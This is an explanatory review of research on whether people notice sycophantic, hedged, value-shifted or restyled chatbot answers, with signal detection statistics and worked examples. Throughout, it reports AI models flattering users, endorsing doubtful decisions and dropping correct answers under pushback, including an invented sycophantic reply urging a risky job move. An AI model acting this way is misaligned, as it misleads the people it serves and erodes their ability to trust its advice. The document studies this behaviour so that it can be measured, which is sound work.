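# How well people detect altered or sycophantic AI answers in blind comparisons

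## What authentic answers, altered answers and blind comparisons are

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies. One model can answer the same question in very different ways, depending on its training and the instructions it receives. Researchers have begun to study whether people notice these differences when nothing on the screen points them out, especially when an answer tells people what they want to hear. This matters because the user is often the last person to check an answer before acting on it. Developers also use people's ratings of answers to train new models, so a fault that raters overlook or enjoy can end up in the product.

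In this invented example, a user tells a chatbot that a friend has offered them a job at a start-up for 30% less pay. The user says they have four months of savings and have more or less decided to take the job, and asks whether it is a good idea. The chatbot might give any of these five answers.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Authentic | I'd wait. Four months of savings is thin cover if a young company misses payroll. Ask how much money it has left, and save up six months' expenses first. |
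| Sycophantic | You've clearly thought this through, and your instinct is right. People with your drive thrive in start-ups, and four months of savings is plenty. Take it. |
| More hedged | It might be worth waiting, perhaps. Four months of savings could be a little thin, depending on the company. You may want to ask how much money it has left, and possibly save somewhat more first. |
| Shifted values | I'd stay put. Your present colleagues are counting on you, and leaving them for something more exciting is hard to justify. Loyalty should come before ambition. |
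| Changed in style only | Not yet! Two jobs first: (1) ask how much money the company has left; (2) get your savings up to six months' expenses. Four is thin cover if a start-up misses payroll. |

The authentic response is the answer a model gives under its normal settings, without an experimenter's interference. The others are altered responses. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or merits warrant. In the sycophantic answer here, the model praises the user's drive without evidence and describes thin savings as ample. Hedging is wording that weakens a claim or expresses uncertainty, such as "perhaps" or "it may be". The hedged answer still contains the advice to wait, but a hurried reader could miss it.

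Value drift is a change in the moral, political or practical priorities that a model's answers express. The value-shifted answer reaches nearly the same verdict as the authentic one but bases it on loyalty instead of money, so anyone who checks only the conclusion will miss the change. The term's meaning varies between papers. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how a model's support for or opposition to positions on topics such as climate change moves during training, which is close to the sense used here. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), the term means a change in a simulated character's values over a series of conversations. A style change alters tone, length, format or word choice and leaves the content the same.

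### How researchers alter an answer

The easiest way to produce altered answers is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, then gave the resulting conversations to other people to read. In an earlier study, they had run a manipulation check, a test of whether the two versions differ in the intended way, and readers saw large differences in agreement, challenge, validation and flattery.

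Having another model rewrite a text gives tighter control, because the rewrite can be compared with the original. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, took Reddit comments telling people they had behaved badly and had a model rewrite them more considerately. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Rewrites can also produce graded levels of sycophancy. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, started from an answer meant to be neutral and had a model rewrite it three times towards sycophancy and three times away from it, each time working from its last output. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores other models' answers, scored the seven resulting levels in close to the intended order (a rank correlation of 0.887, where 1 would be perfect).

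Further training changes the model itself, and it can change more than the researchers intend. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected real chatbot conversations, had the answers rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models on the results. The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals, and the gap grew to 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Training on cold, curt rewrites of the same conversations did no comparable damage, so the warmth itself is the likely cause. This complicates detection tests, because a participant might pick out the warm version by a factual error and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that they had noticed the tone.

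Training also lets researchers set the strength of a shift in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) trained models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%.

The remaining method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. At each stage of processing, a model represents text as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over answers that show a trait, then subtract the average for answers that lack it. The difference, *w*, works as a direction for the trait. As the model writes an answer, they replace its internal state *h* with *h* + *αw*. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

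Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a trained version of such a direction to make Meta's Llama-3.1-70B more or less eager to befriend its users. The settings ran from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's default) to +1 (warm and personal). In a check with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose linearly with the setting. The researchers preferred steering to prompting because participants can override a prompt with their own instructions. But changing a model's internals may not noticeably change its replies. For *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), a reviewer compared replies steered to sound more distant with control replies, without knowing which was which, and judged many of the pairs about the same. A detection study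 without a manipulation check is hard to interpret, because there may have been no difference to detect.

### What counts as sycophancy

The sycophantic answer about the start-up job both takes the user's side on a decision and compliments the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines these two behaviours so that neither implies the other. Suppose a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that knows the right answer and still replies "5" shows sycophantic agreement, with or without a compliment. If the model calls the user brilliant, that is sycophantic praise, or flattery, whether or not its answer is correct. Agreeing with a true claim is genuine agreement. By steering the model, the researchers could raise or lower each of the three behaviours with almost no effect on the others. A person could likewise notice flattery easily but miss sycophantic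 agreement, and a single score for "detecting sycophancy" would hide that difference.

Arithmetic has a right answer, and most requests for advice do not. For such cases Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, proposed a social definition. They borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in company, and call a model socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face to excess. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring method, covers four forms of this:

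- validation, or endorsing the user's feelings and point of view;
- indirectness, or hedging and vague suggestions where clear guidance is due;
- framing, or accepting a doubtful premise without question;
- moral sycophancy, or siding with whichever party to a quarrel happens to be asking.

For the first three, the score is the model's rate minus the rate among human replies to the same questions, so zero means the model does it as often as people do. On everyday advice questions, the models validated the user in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people. To test the fourth, Cheng and colleagues presented the same quarrel from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

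Under this definition, hedging can be a form of sycophancy, so the hedged and sycophantic answers in the example are less distinct than they look in the table. Sycophancy can also be hard to separate from style. When Isley and colleagues scored the considerate rewrites on the ELEPHANT measures and a related test for positivity, the rewrites came out as markedly more sycophantic than the blunt originals, although nearly all still told the person they were in the wrong. Isley and colleagues conclude that such measures penalise good manners. That seems right when a reply states its verdict clearly, but less so when the softening hides the verdict.

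*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on sycophancy and shows how broadly the term is used. It sorts the behaviours by target (the user's position or the user as a person) and by openness (stated outright or conveyed through tone, framing and omission). Forty-four of the papers are about models openly giving way on checkable facts, and only one is about unspoken deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard of criticism.

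Ye and colleagues' most striking example is Google's Gemini, which ranks as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) disputed models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often the models changed them. Gemini did so most often, in 62.47% of cases. In ELEPHANT, which uses questions about personal life, Gemini was the least sycophantic of 11 models. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the two benchmarks measuring different behaviours, which must be a large part of the explanation. But the tests also used different versions, Gemini-1.5-Pro in SycEval and Gemini-1.5-Flash in ELEPHANT. SycEval also counts a change as sycophantic even when the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, which accounts for 53.22 of Gemini's 62.47 percentage points. Gemini had the lowest rate of the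 three models tested for changes from right to wrong, the ones most people would object to.

Specialists disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 of them to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language conveying deference averaged only 0.21, close to neutral. The group's average ratings were very stable, but any two experts often differed widely on the same behaviour. A participant in an experiment who doesn't call an answer sycophantic may therefore have missed something, or may have a different threshold for sycophancy.

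A person who correctly picks out the authentic answer has identified the model's usual behaviour, which may itself be sycophantic. The LLM judge used by Bohacek and colleagues scored even the starting answers, which were meant to be neutral, as leaning sycophantic. Most of the experts surveyed (88.7%) blame training on human preferences, and Cheng and colleagues found that the answers people prefer in common training datasets are more validating and more indirect than the ones they reject. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after every stage of training and found most of the sycophancy already present before the preference stage, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Human ratings may reward sycophancy without being its main source, at least in models of that size.

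### Blind comparisons and the four tasks

A comparison is blind when the people judging the texts cannot tell from labels, order or layout where each text came from. In *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), annotators saw two texts marked A and B in random order, and the researchers withheld the key. Raters may also need to be prevented from seeing one another's scores and any automated score. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two people scored 180 answers in differently shuffled lists, without seeing the model's name, the steering strength or the automated score.

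Participants in a blind comparison can still know that some of the texts are altered. Finding an alteration after researchers have said to look for one is prompted detection. Noticing one without any warning is unprompted detection. Ordinary users get no warning, and they normally see only one answer, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Studies give people one of four tasks. In the most direct, participants pick the authentic text from a set or label texts one by one as authentic or altered. A test that makes them choose one of a fixed number of options is called a forced choice. In a small example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), seven people saw pairs of messages to a chatbot and had to say which message a real user had written and which was a rewrite. They often mistook the rewrite for the original. Such results are hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, which is the share that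 guessing would get right, and the participants' sensitivity, which is their ability to tell the two kinds apart after accounting for any habit of favouring one label. No published study appears to have shown people an authentic answer alongside all four alterations and asked them to find the authentic one, so most of what is known comes from partial versions of that test and from the other three tasks.

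In a rating task, people score an answer on a scale and the researchers check whether the scores change with the alteration. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read responses written at five levels, from critical to gushing, and rate statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." The ratings rose with the levels, as intended. Participants learn what to look for from such statements, so this is a prompted task even if nobody mentions an alteration.

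Conversation comes closer to real use. Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to chat every weekday for four weeks with a model set to a fixed level of friendliness. The participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful they found it. They had no second version to compare it with, and their ratings are only indirect evidence of what they noticed.

Votes are preference tests, in which people choose the answer they like better. In a side-by-side experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 people saw an original reply next to a more considerate rewrite, in random order, and rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. They noticed a difference, but the experiment didn't test detection because nobody asked them which version was the original. People can also prefer a worse answer. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model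 in April 2025 after acknowledging that it was sycophantic.

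## How accuracy is scored and what it says about sensitivity

If people pick out the authentic answer 60% of the time, they may be barely noticing the alteration or noticing it easily, depending on the task. Signal detection theory provides methods for telling these cases apart. It comes from electrical engineering, where one of its uses was to help radar separate the echo of an enemy aircraft from random electrical noise. Food scientists later adopted it to find out whether tasters can distinguish two nearly identical products, as Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010) recount in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*.

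### Five designs and their chance levels

A blind test of altered answers can take any of these forms:

- **Yes/no:** the rater reads one answer and labels it authentic or altered.
- **Two options:** the rater reads an authentic answer and an altered one, and picks the authentic one.
- **Several options:** the rater picks the authentic answer from a set that also holds two or more altered ones.
- **Triangle:** two of three answers come from the same version of the model, and the rater picks the odd one out.
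- **Matching:** the rater reads a labelled reference, then picks which of two further answers comes from the same version. Food scientists call this the duo-trio test.

Someone who guesses among *m* options is right 1/*m* of the time. The chance level is therefore 50% with two options, 33.3% in a triangle test and 25% with four options. In a yes/no test it is 50% if half the answers are altered. The usual correction for guessing is

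corrected score = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*),

where *p* is the proportion correct. The result is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four.

Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, considers it almost always unreasonable to interpret a corrected score of 0.20 as meaning that raters knew the answer in 20% of trials and guessed in the rest. People mostly have hunches of varying strength. The correction also ignores differences in difficulty between tasks with the same chance level. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), accounts for both.

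### Sensitivity and response bias

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory for yes/no tests. When the theory is applied to chatbots, each answer gives the rater an impression of how "off" it seems. Altered answers seem more off on average, but impressions vary, so some authentic answers seem more off than some altered ones. The rater sets a threshold, called the criterion, and labels everything above it "altered". Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of answer, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the rater cannot tell them apart.

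Response bias depends on where the rater puts the criterion. Imagine a suspicious rater who says "altered" to 90% of altered answers (hits) and to 60% of authentic ones (false alarms). A trusting rater has 40% hits and 10% false alarms. If the experimenters had shown them only altered answers, the suspicious rater would have looked more than twice as good. The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

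where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. For the suspicious rater this gives 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and for the trusting one −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. They are equally sensitive. Both also label 65% of the answers correctly (if half are altered), while an unbiased rater with the same sensitivity would manage 70%. The bias itself is *c* = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]/2, which is −0.77 for the suspicious rater and +0.77 for the trusting one.

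This separation works only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve and vary equally. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal variation as the more doubtful assumption. Sycophantic answers might well vary more than authentic ones, since some are full of praise and others simply agree with the user. Researchers can't check this assumption from yes/no answers alone, but they can if raters also report their confidence on a scale.

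A perfect score makes d′ infinite, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people judged whether their teammates were AI or human, uses a common correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. Ten hits out of ten then count as 10.5 out of 11, for which z is 1.69. The calculation leaves out "not sure" responses, so its d′ covers only the cases in which people chose AI or human.

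Forced choice avoids the problem of the criterion because raters compare the answers with each other, but they can still favour a position. In *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980), volunteers smelled three identical samples and had to name the odd one out. In 108 trials, they chose the first sample 47 times, the middle one 26 times and the last one 35 times. Researchers therefore need to vary the order of the answers.

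### The same percentage in different designs

In a two-option test, the rater compares two impressions of how authentic an answer seems. The gap between them averages d′, and since both impressions vary, the gap has a standard deviation of √2. The proportion correct is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ reverses z and turns a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. Rearranged, this is

d′ = √2 · z(*p*).

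Wichchukit and O'Mahony suggest using this test to get a feel for the d′ scale. On this test, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct and a d′ of 2 to 92%.

With *m* options, the authentic answer has to beat all the others. Call its impression *x*. Any one altered answer falls below *x* with probability Φ(*x*), so all *m* − 1 of them do with probability Φ(*x*)ᵐ⁻¹. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives

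*p* = ∫ φ(*x* − d′) Φ(*x*)ᵐ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the height of the normal curve and the integral runs over all values of *x*. No simple formula turns this round to give d′, so researchers use software or published tables, such as Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), *A revised table of d’ for M-alternative forced choice*.

Triangle and matching tests are harder because nobody tells the raters what kind of difference to look for. In a triangle test, they have to judge which two answers are closest to each other. They succeed only if the two answers from the same version seem more alike than either does to the third, and random variation often spoils that. Putting all five designs through their formulas gives these values:

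| Design | Chance level | d′ at 60% correct | Percentage correct at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, without response bias | 50% | 0.51 | 69% |
| Two options | 50% | 0.36 | 76% |
| Four options | 25% | 1.15 | 55% |
| Triangle | 33.3% | 1.98 | 42% |
| Matching to a reference | 50% | 1.12 | 58% |

An accuracy of 60% in a triangle test thus reflects more than five times the sensitivity of 60% accuracy in a choice between two. The yes/no row uses the conversion d′ = 2 · z(*p*), as does *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020).

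Frijters tested whether different tasks give the same d′. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute smelled scented paper strips in sets of three. In some sessions they picked the odd one out, and in others the strongest or the weakest. At the highest concentration, two groups found the odd strip 59% and 56% of the time. When told to look for the strongest or weakest, participants were right 78% and 72% of the time. The order reverses for d′, which was 1.94 and 1.75 for the odd strip and 1.55 and 1.32 for the strongest or weakest. But each of these figures comes from only 54 trials, and across all concentrations the tasks did not differ significantly in how d′ rose with the strength of the smell. *The observed variance of dʹ estimates* also reports no significant difference in the same judges' average d′ across three kinds of test.

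Two glasses of milk from the same carton taste nearly the same, but a model seldom words an answer the same way twice. If a triangle test used two identical copies of the authentic answer, raters could find the odd one by matching words, so each answer has to be generated separately. The ordinary variation between the model's answers then makes the odd one harder to identify.

The other complication is that, in the four-option test, the integral holds only if all the altered answers are equally easy to confuse with the authentic one. If one is sycophantic, one hedged and one value-shifted, they probably aren't. A rater who always spots the sycophantic answer and guesses among the other three will score 33%, and one who can rule out two altered answers will score 50%, though neither has recognised the authentic answer. You can't tell this from accuracy alone, so a study should also report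 which altered answers people chose.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people each see a different question with four answers, one authentic and three altered. They choose independently, and 40 of them pick the authentic answer. The corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. If the integral's assumptions hold, d′ is about 0.52.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), but it tends to be too narrow in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that with 100 observations, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

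[*p* + 1.96²/2*n* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 1.96²/4*n*²)] / (1 + 1.96²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.40 and *n* = 100, the confidence interval runs from 30.9% to 49.8%. This is equivalent to 0.08 to 0.33 as corrected scores, or 0.22 to 0.83 as d′. If each choice has a 25% chance of success, the probability of guessing 40 or more correctly is 0.0007, so luck is a poor explanation. How well people can tell the answers apart is much less certain because the interval is wide.

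### When choices come in clusters

Few studies recruit a new person and write a new question for every choice. If ten raters make ten choices each, some raters will be better than others, and 100 choices will hold less information than 100 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)].

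Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s* is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and *s̄* is the average of *s*. The sum covers every pair of different choices from the same rater, counted in both orders. If a rater's choices tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On three standard tests of language models, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones.

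Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula, too, gives unreliable intervals when there is little data. A cautious alternative is to treat each rater's total as a single observation and use Student's t distribution, which widens the interval for small samples. If the ten raters get 8, 7, 6, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 right out of ten, the overall score is still 40%, but the interval now runs from 23.5% to 56.5%, which includes the chance level.

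Shared questions can add more uncertainty. Suppose 100 people each answer one of five questions, with 20 people per question, and the numbers correct are 15, 11, 7, 4 and 3. Treating each question as one observation gives an interval for accuracy from 9% to 71%. Recruiting more people would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from which five questions the researchers chose.

The test against pure guessing is more robust to differences between raters. As Christensen points out, people who are all guessing don't differ in ability, so the ordinary test doesn't reject too often for that reason. Forty correct choices from ten raters would still be good evidence that some of them can detect something. This reasoning doesn't hold when raters share questions, because people who can't recognise the authentic answer may still share a preference for the longest one, which will be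 authentic on some questions.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) shows how much clustering can matter. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, 12 of them after a warning that an AI detector would scan the result. Then 251 judges compared a warned writer's text with an unwarned writer's and picked the one "written by a human", making 1,999 choices in all. They chose the warned writer 54.13% of the time, a d′ of about 0.15. Tabach treats every choice as independent and calculates a 0.000243 probability of a result at least this far from 50% by chance. But the choices concern only 41 texts, so a few convincing writers in the warned group could have produced the result. If clustering made the true standard error 1.9 times the ordinary one, well within the range Miller found, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

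### How many trials a small effect needs

Before running a test, researchers can work out how many choices they need to have a good chance of detecting an effect, usually 80%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the chance level and *p*₁ the true accuracy. With four options and a true accuracy of 40%, 57 independent choices are enough. With a true accuracy of 30%, it takes about 480. If the choices came from raters who made ten each and differed as much as those in the example, the number would rise to roughly 1,070.

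The test design matters at least as much. Christensen calculates that a triangle test needs 297 trials to detect a d′ of 0.9, while a two-option test needs fewer than 30. A triangle test with 300 trials would be slightly less likely to detect it than one with 297, because the number of correct answers needed for significance goes up in whole steps.

To show that people cannot detect an alteration, researchers need a different test, in which they choose the largest effect they would be willing to ignore and then show that the true effect is smaller. In another of Christensen's examples, researchers run 100 matching trials to show that raters detect the difference less than a third of the time. If the difference is undetectable, the test succeeds 95.6% of the time. If raters detect it a fifth of the time, which is still below the limit, the test succeeds only 37.7% of the time. A small study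 in which raters fail to beat chance is therefore weak evidence that people cannot detect an alteration.

### Why raters need a reference

Even in a large study, a score at chance has two possible explanations. The texts may contain too little information to tell them apart, or the judge may not use that information properly. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, call these failures of encoding and readout. In their experiments, more than 3,800 people read pairs of short answers about a story, one by a person and one by an AI model, and had to find either the human answer or the AI one. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People did far worse than the texts allowed, with a d′ of 0.77 when they had to find the AI answer and 0.27 when they had to find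 the human one, even though finding either answer in a pair also identifies the other.

Zhao and colleagues also used AI models as judges. GPT-4's d′ was 0.79 when it was asked to identify the AI answer, but −1.11, far below chance, when it was asked to identify the human answer. In both tasks it relied heavily on length and tended to pick the longer answer, which was usually the AI's. A score reliably below chance means the judge can distinguish the answers but mislabels them.

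People could make the same kind of mistake with altered answers. Someone who thinks of chatbots as flatterers might take the sycophantic answer for the authentic one every time. In the four-option example, 16 or fewer correct choices out of 100 would suggest this, because guessing produces a score that low only about 2% of the time. Stanislaw and Todorov note that participants who mix up the response options can also score below chance. High and low scores can also cancel out in the average. If half the raters in a two-option test score 90% and the other half 10%, the average is 50%, even though everyone sees the difference. Researchers should therefore check individual scores before concluding that nobody noticed a difference.

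To pick the authentic answer, people must therefore see a difference and know which version is normal for the model. The authenticity test in food science is a close parallel. Frandsen, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2003), in *Subtle differences in milk*, recruited people who drank milk regularly and told them an upsetting story about foreign milk in Denmark. The idea was that regular drinkers expect milk to taste a certain way, even if they can't put it into words. Frandsen, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2007), in *Feelings as a basis for discrimination*, found that such drinkers were better at telling milks apart in an authenticity test than when asked whether two samples were the same or different.

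Someone who uses a particular chatbot every day may have a similar sense of its normal answers, but a participant who has never used it will not. General experience with AI seems an unreliable substitute. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) lists familiarity with AI output as a likely influence on detection. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's answer but had no clear advantage at finding the human answer in the same pairs, or at either task with GPT-4.

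Researchers can show participants what the normal version is like before the test. *Cognitive decision strategies adopted by consumers in reminder difference tests*, by Stocks, Shepherd and colleagues, describes reminder tasks, in which tasters try the reference product before the test samples. A reference can also make the measurement steadier. In *The observed variance of dʹ estimates*, a two-option test with a reference gave less variable results than a triangle test when the difference was hard to detect. For a chatbot, the reference could be several of the model's normal answers to other questions, which would show its usual tone, length and degree of caution without letting raters match the wording. Giving these samples to a randomly chosen half of the participants would help show whether a score at chance means that people couldn't see the difference or that they didn't know which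 version was normal. The second explanation is right if accuracy rises only in the group that saw the samples.

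## Tests in which people pick or label the altered text

Nobody appears to have published a test in which people try to tell a model's authentic answer from an altered one, even for any one of the four alterations. The nearest evidence comes from studies of whether people can tell human writing from machine writing, or one model's writing from another's.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) is the closest match in design. The researchers further trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept the model's first four answers to each, regardless of quality. Participants had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Members of the public were right 24% of the time, readers of philosophy blogs 48%, and experts on Dennett's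 work 51%, compared with the 80% the researchers had expected from the experts.

The forced-choice formula gives a d′ of about 1.05 for the experts and only about 0.17 for the public. The experts' d′ would give 77% correct in a choice between two answers. The formula suits this test well because all four wrong answers came from the same model under the same settings. Knowing Dennett's field helped, but knowing his work in depth added little, at least among the 25 experts who took part.

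### Authentic and altered answers side by side

*Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers from the official versions of three models with answers from versions trained further to sound more conversational. People saw an answer from each version side by side, without labels, and chose the more human-like one. Across 2,000 votes, they chose the retrained version more often for all three models, so many of them must have seen a difference in style. But the question didn't test whether they knew which answer came from the official version. Someone who noticed the difference could have identified the official version if they expected chatbots to sound stiff, but would have got it wrong if they expected them to be chatty.

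*Don't Ask* (2026) used an AI judge, but its control would also be useful in tests with people. It steered models towards traits such as happiness and impulsiveness, then asked another model which of two answers sounded happier or more impulsive. Depending on the model and the trait, the judge chose the answer steered towards the trait in 63% to 97% of pairs, with a median of 82%. Stronger steering made the choice easier in 30 of 32 combinations. As a control, the judge also compared pairs of unsteered answers, for which the expected score was 50%. A clear departure from 50% would have pointed to a fault in the test, such as a preference for whichever answer came first.

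In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated 73 responses for sycophancy without knowing which version of Google's Gemini had written each one. They agreed moderately on whether a response was sycophantic (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but much less on how severe it was (0.21). They also treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as almost the same thing (a correlation of 0.71), whereas four AI judges distinguished between them. People who confuse the two could miss the flattery in an answer that praises a user's question and then declines to help. The panel was small, though, and knew the study's hypotheses.

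### AI-altered LinkedIn posts

The best-documented labelling test used human posts rewritten by AI. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. They had two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's much smaller Gemma3:4b, rewrite each post with four different prompts. The 48 rewrites were on average 42% longer than the originals.

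Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three altered posts, one at a time, and never two versions of the same post. They first rated how trustworthy and transparent the posts seemed, without any mention of AI. In the second part, which tested prompted detection, they saw the posts again and rated how much they agreed that a human had written each post without using AI.

Participants correctly identified 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the altered ones. Joos and colleagues describe the overall accuracy of 49.1% as near chance and conclude that readers cannot detect the alteration, but the counts behind these percentages suggest a different conclusion.

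| | Judged altered | Judged human | Don't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered posts | 276 | 275 | 91 | 642 |
| Human posts | 48 | 144 | 22 | 214 |

If the participants had given the same mix of answers at random, they would have been right about 41% of the time, so the chance level here is about 41% rather than 50%. Three-quarters of the posts were altered, so calling every post altered would have scored 75% and calling every post human would have scored 25%.

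Excluding "don't know" answers, participants called 50.1% of the altered posts altered (hits) and 25.0% of the human posts altered (false alarms), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.68. Counting every "don't know" as "human" gives 0.58, and counting every one as "altered" gives 0.63, so sensitivity is roughly 0.6 in all three cases. The response bias *c*, again excluding "don't know" answers, was +0.34, meaning participants leaned towards answering "human".

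That lean explains how people could miss half the altered posts and still have some ability to recognise them. They were twice as likely to call a post altered when it was as when it wasn't. Unbiased raters with a d′ of 0.6 would label 62% of posts correctly if half were altered, and would choose correctly 66% of the time in a side-by-side test.

If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the d′ of 0.68 would run from 0.46 to 0.90. The real uncertainty is greater because the experiment used only six original posts, and accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 67.7% depending on the post.

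Raters in *PersonaFactory* (2026) also tended to label messages as human. They judged 88 messages to chatbots, half written by real users and half rewritten by a model, and labelled 59.1% of the rewrites as human. Their accuracy was 55.3%, with an interval from 44.7% to 65.4%, so they may have been guessing. Based on the counts, d′ was about 0.3 and *c* was about +0.4. AI judges labelled even more of the rewrites as human, from 83% to 89%.

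Jeff Hancock, a specialist in deception, says in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people are generally bad at detecting deception because they trust by default. Chatbot users may likewise assume that an answer is normal unless something stands out.

In the LinkedIn study, detection also depended on which model had rewritten the post. The next table excludes "don't know" answers and uses a false-alarm rate of 25% throughout.

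| Instruction to the model | Claude posts judged altered | Gemma posts judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the post | 50.6% (d′ 0.69) | 40.6% (d′ 0.44) |
| Fit LinkedIn, but don't sound like AI | 58.0% (d′ 0.88) | 45.3% (d′ 0.56) |
| Fit LinkedIn | 50.6% (d′ 0.69) | 45.5% (d′ 0.56) |
| Fit LinkedIn and add a new idea | 60.3% (d′ 0.94) | 50.0% (d′ 0.67) |

Claude's rewrites were easier to spot with every prompt, and the overall gap between the models is too large to attribute to chance. The differences between prompts are less certain. Joos and colleagues say that asking a model not to sound like AI backfired, because participants spotted 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% of the posts a model was only asked to refine (counting "don't know" as a miss). But each figure comes from only about 160 judgements, so a six-point gap could easily arise by chance.

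People were about as likely to spot a light rewrite as a heavy one, probably because they never saw the original and had to rely on their idea of how AI writing sounds.

Trust ratings for altered and human posts differed by only 0.016 points on a five-point scale. People's labels showed that they could tell the posts apart, but a study that collected only ratings would have missed this.

### Imitated politicians

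People may not recognise the original even when they see it. In an earlier study, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* while impersonating people who had appeared on it. About half of these people were politicians, and the others included journalists, business people and doctors. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated how likely it was that the answers came from the named speakers.

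When participants saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers by 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, not the d′ used in detection tests). When they saw both answers side by side, they still rated the imitations as more authentic, but the gap shrank to 0.22. Participants would probably have scored below chance if asked to pick the real answer.

Background knowledge may narrow the gap as much as a side-by-side comparison does. When another group saw single answers along with the speaker's biography, the gap was 0.28, almost as small as with the side-by-side view.

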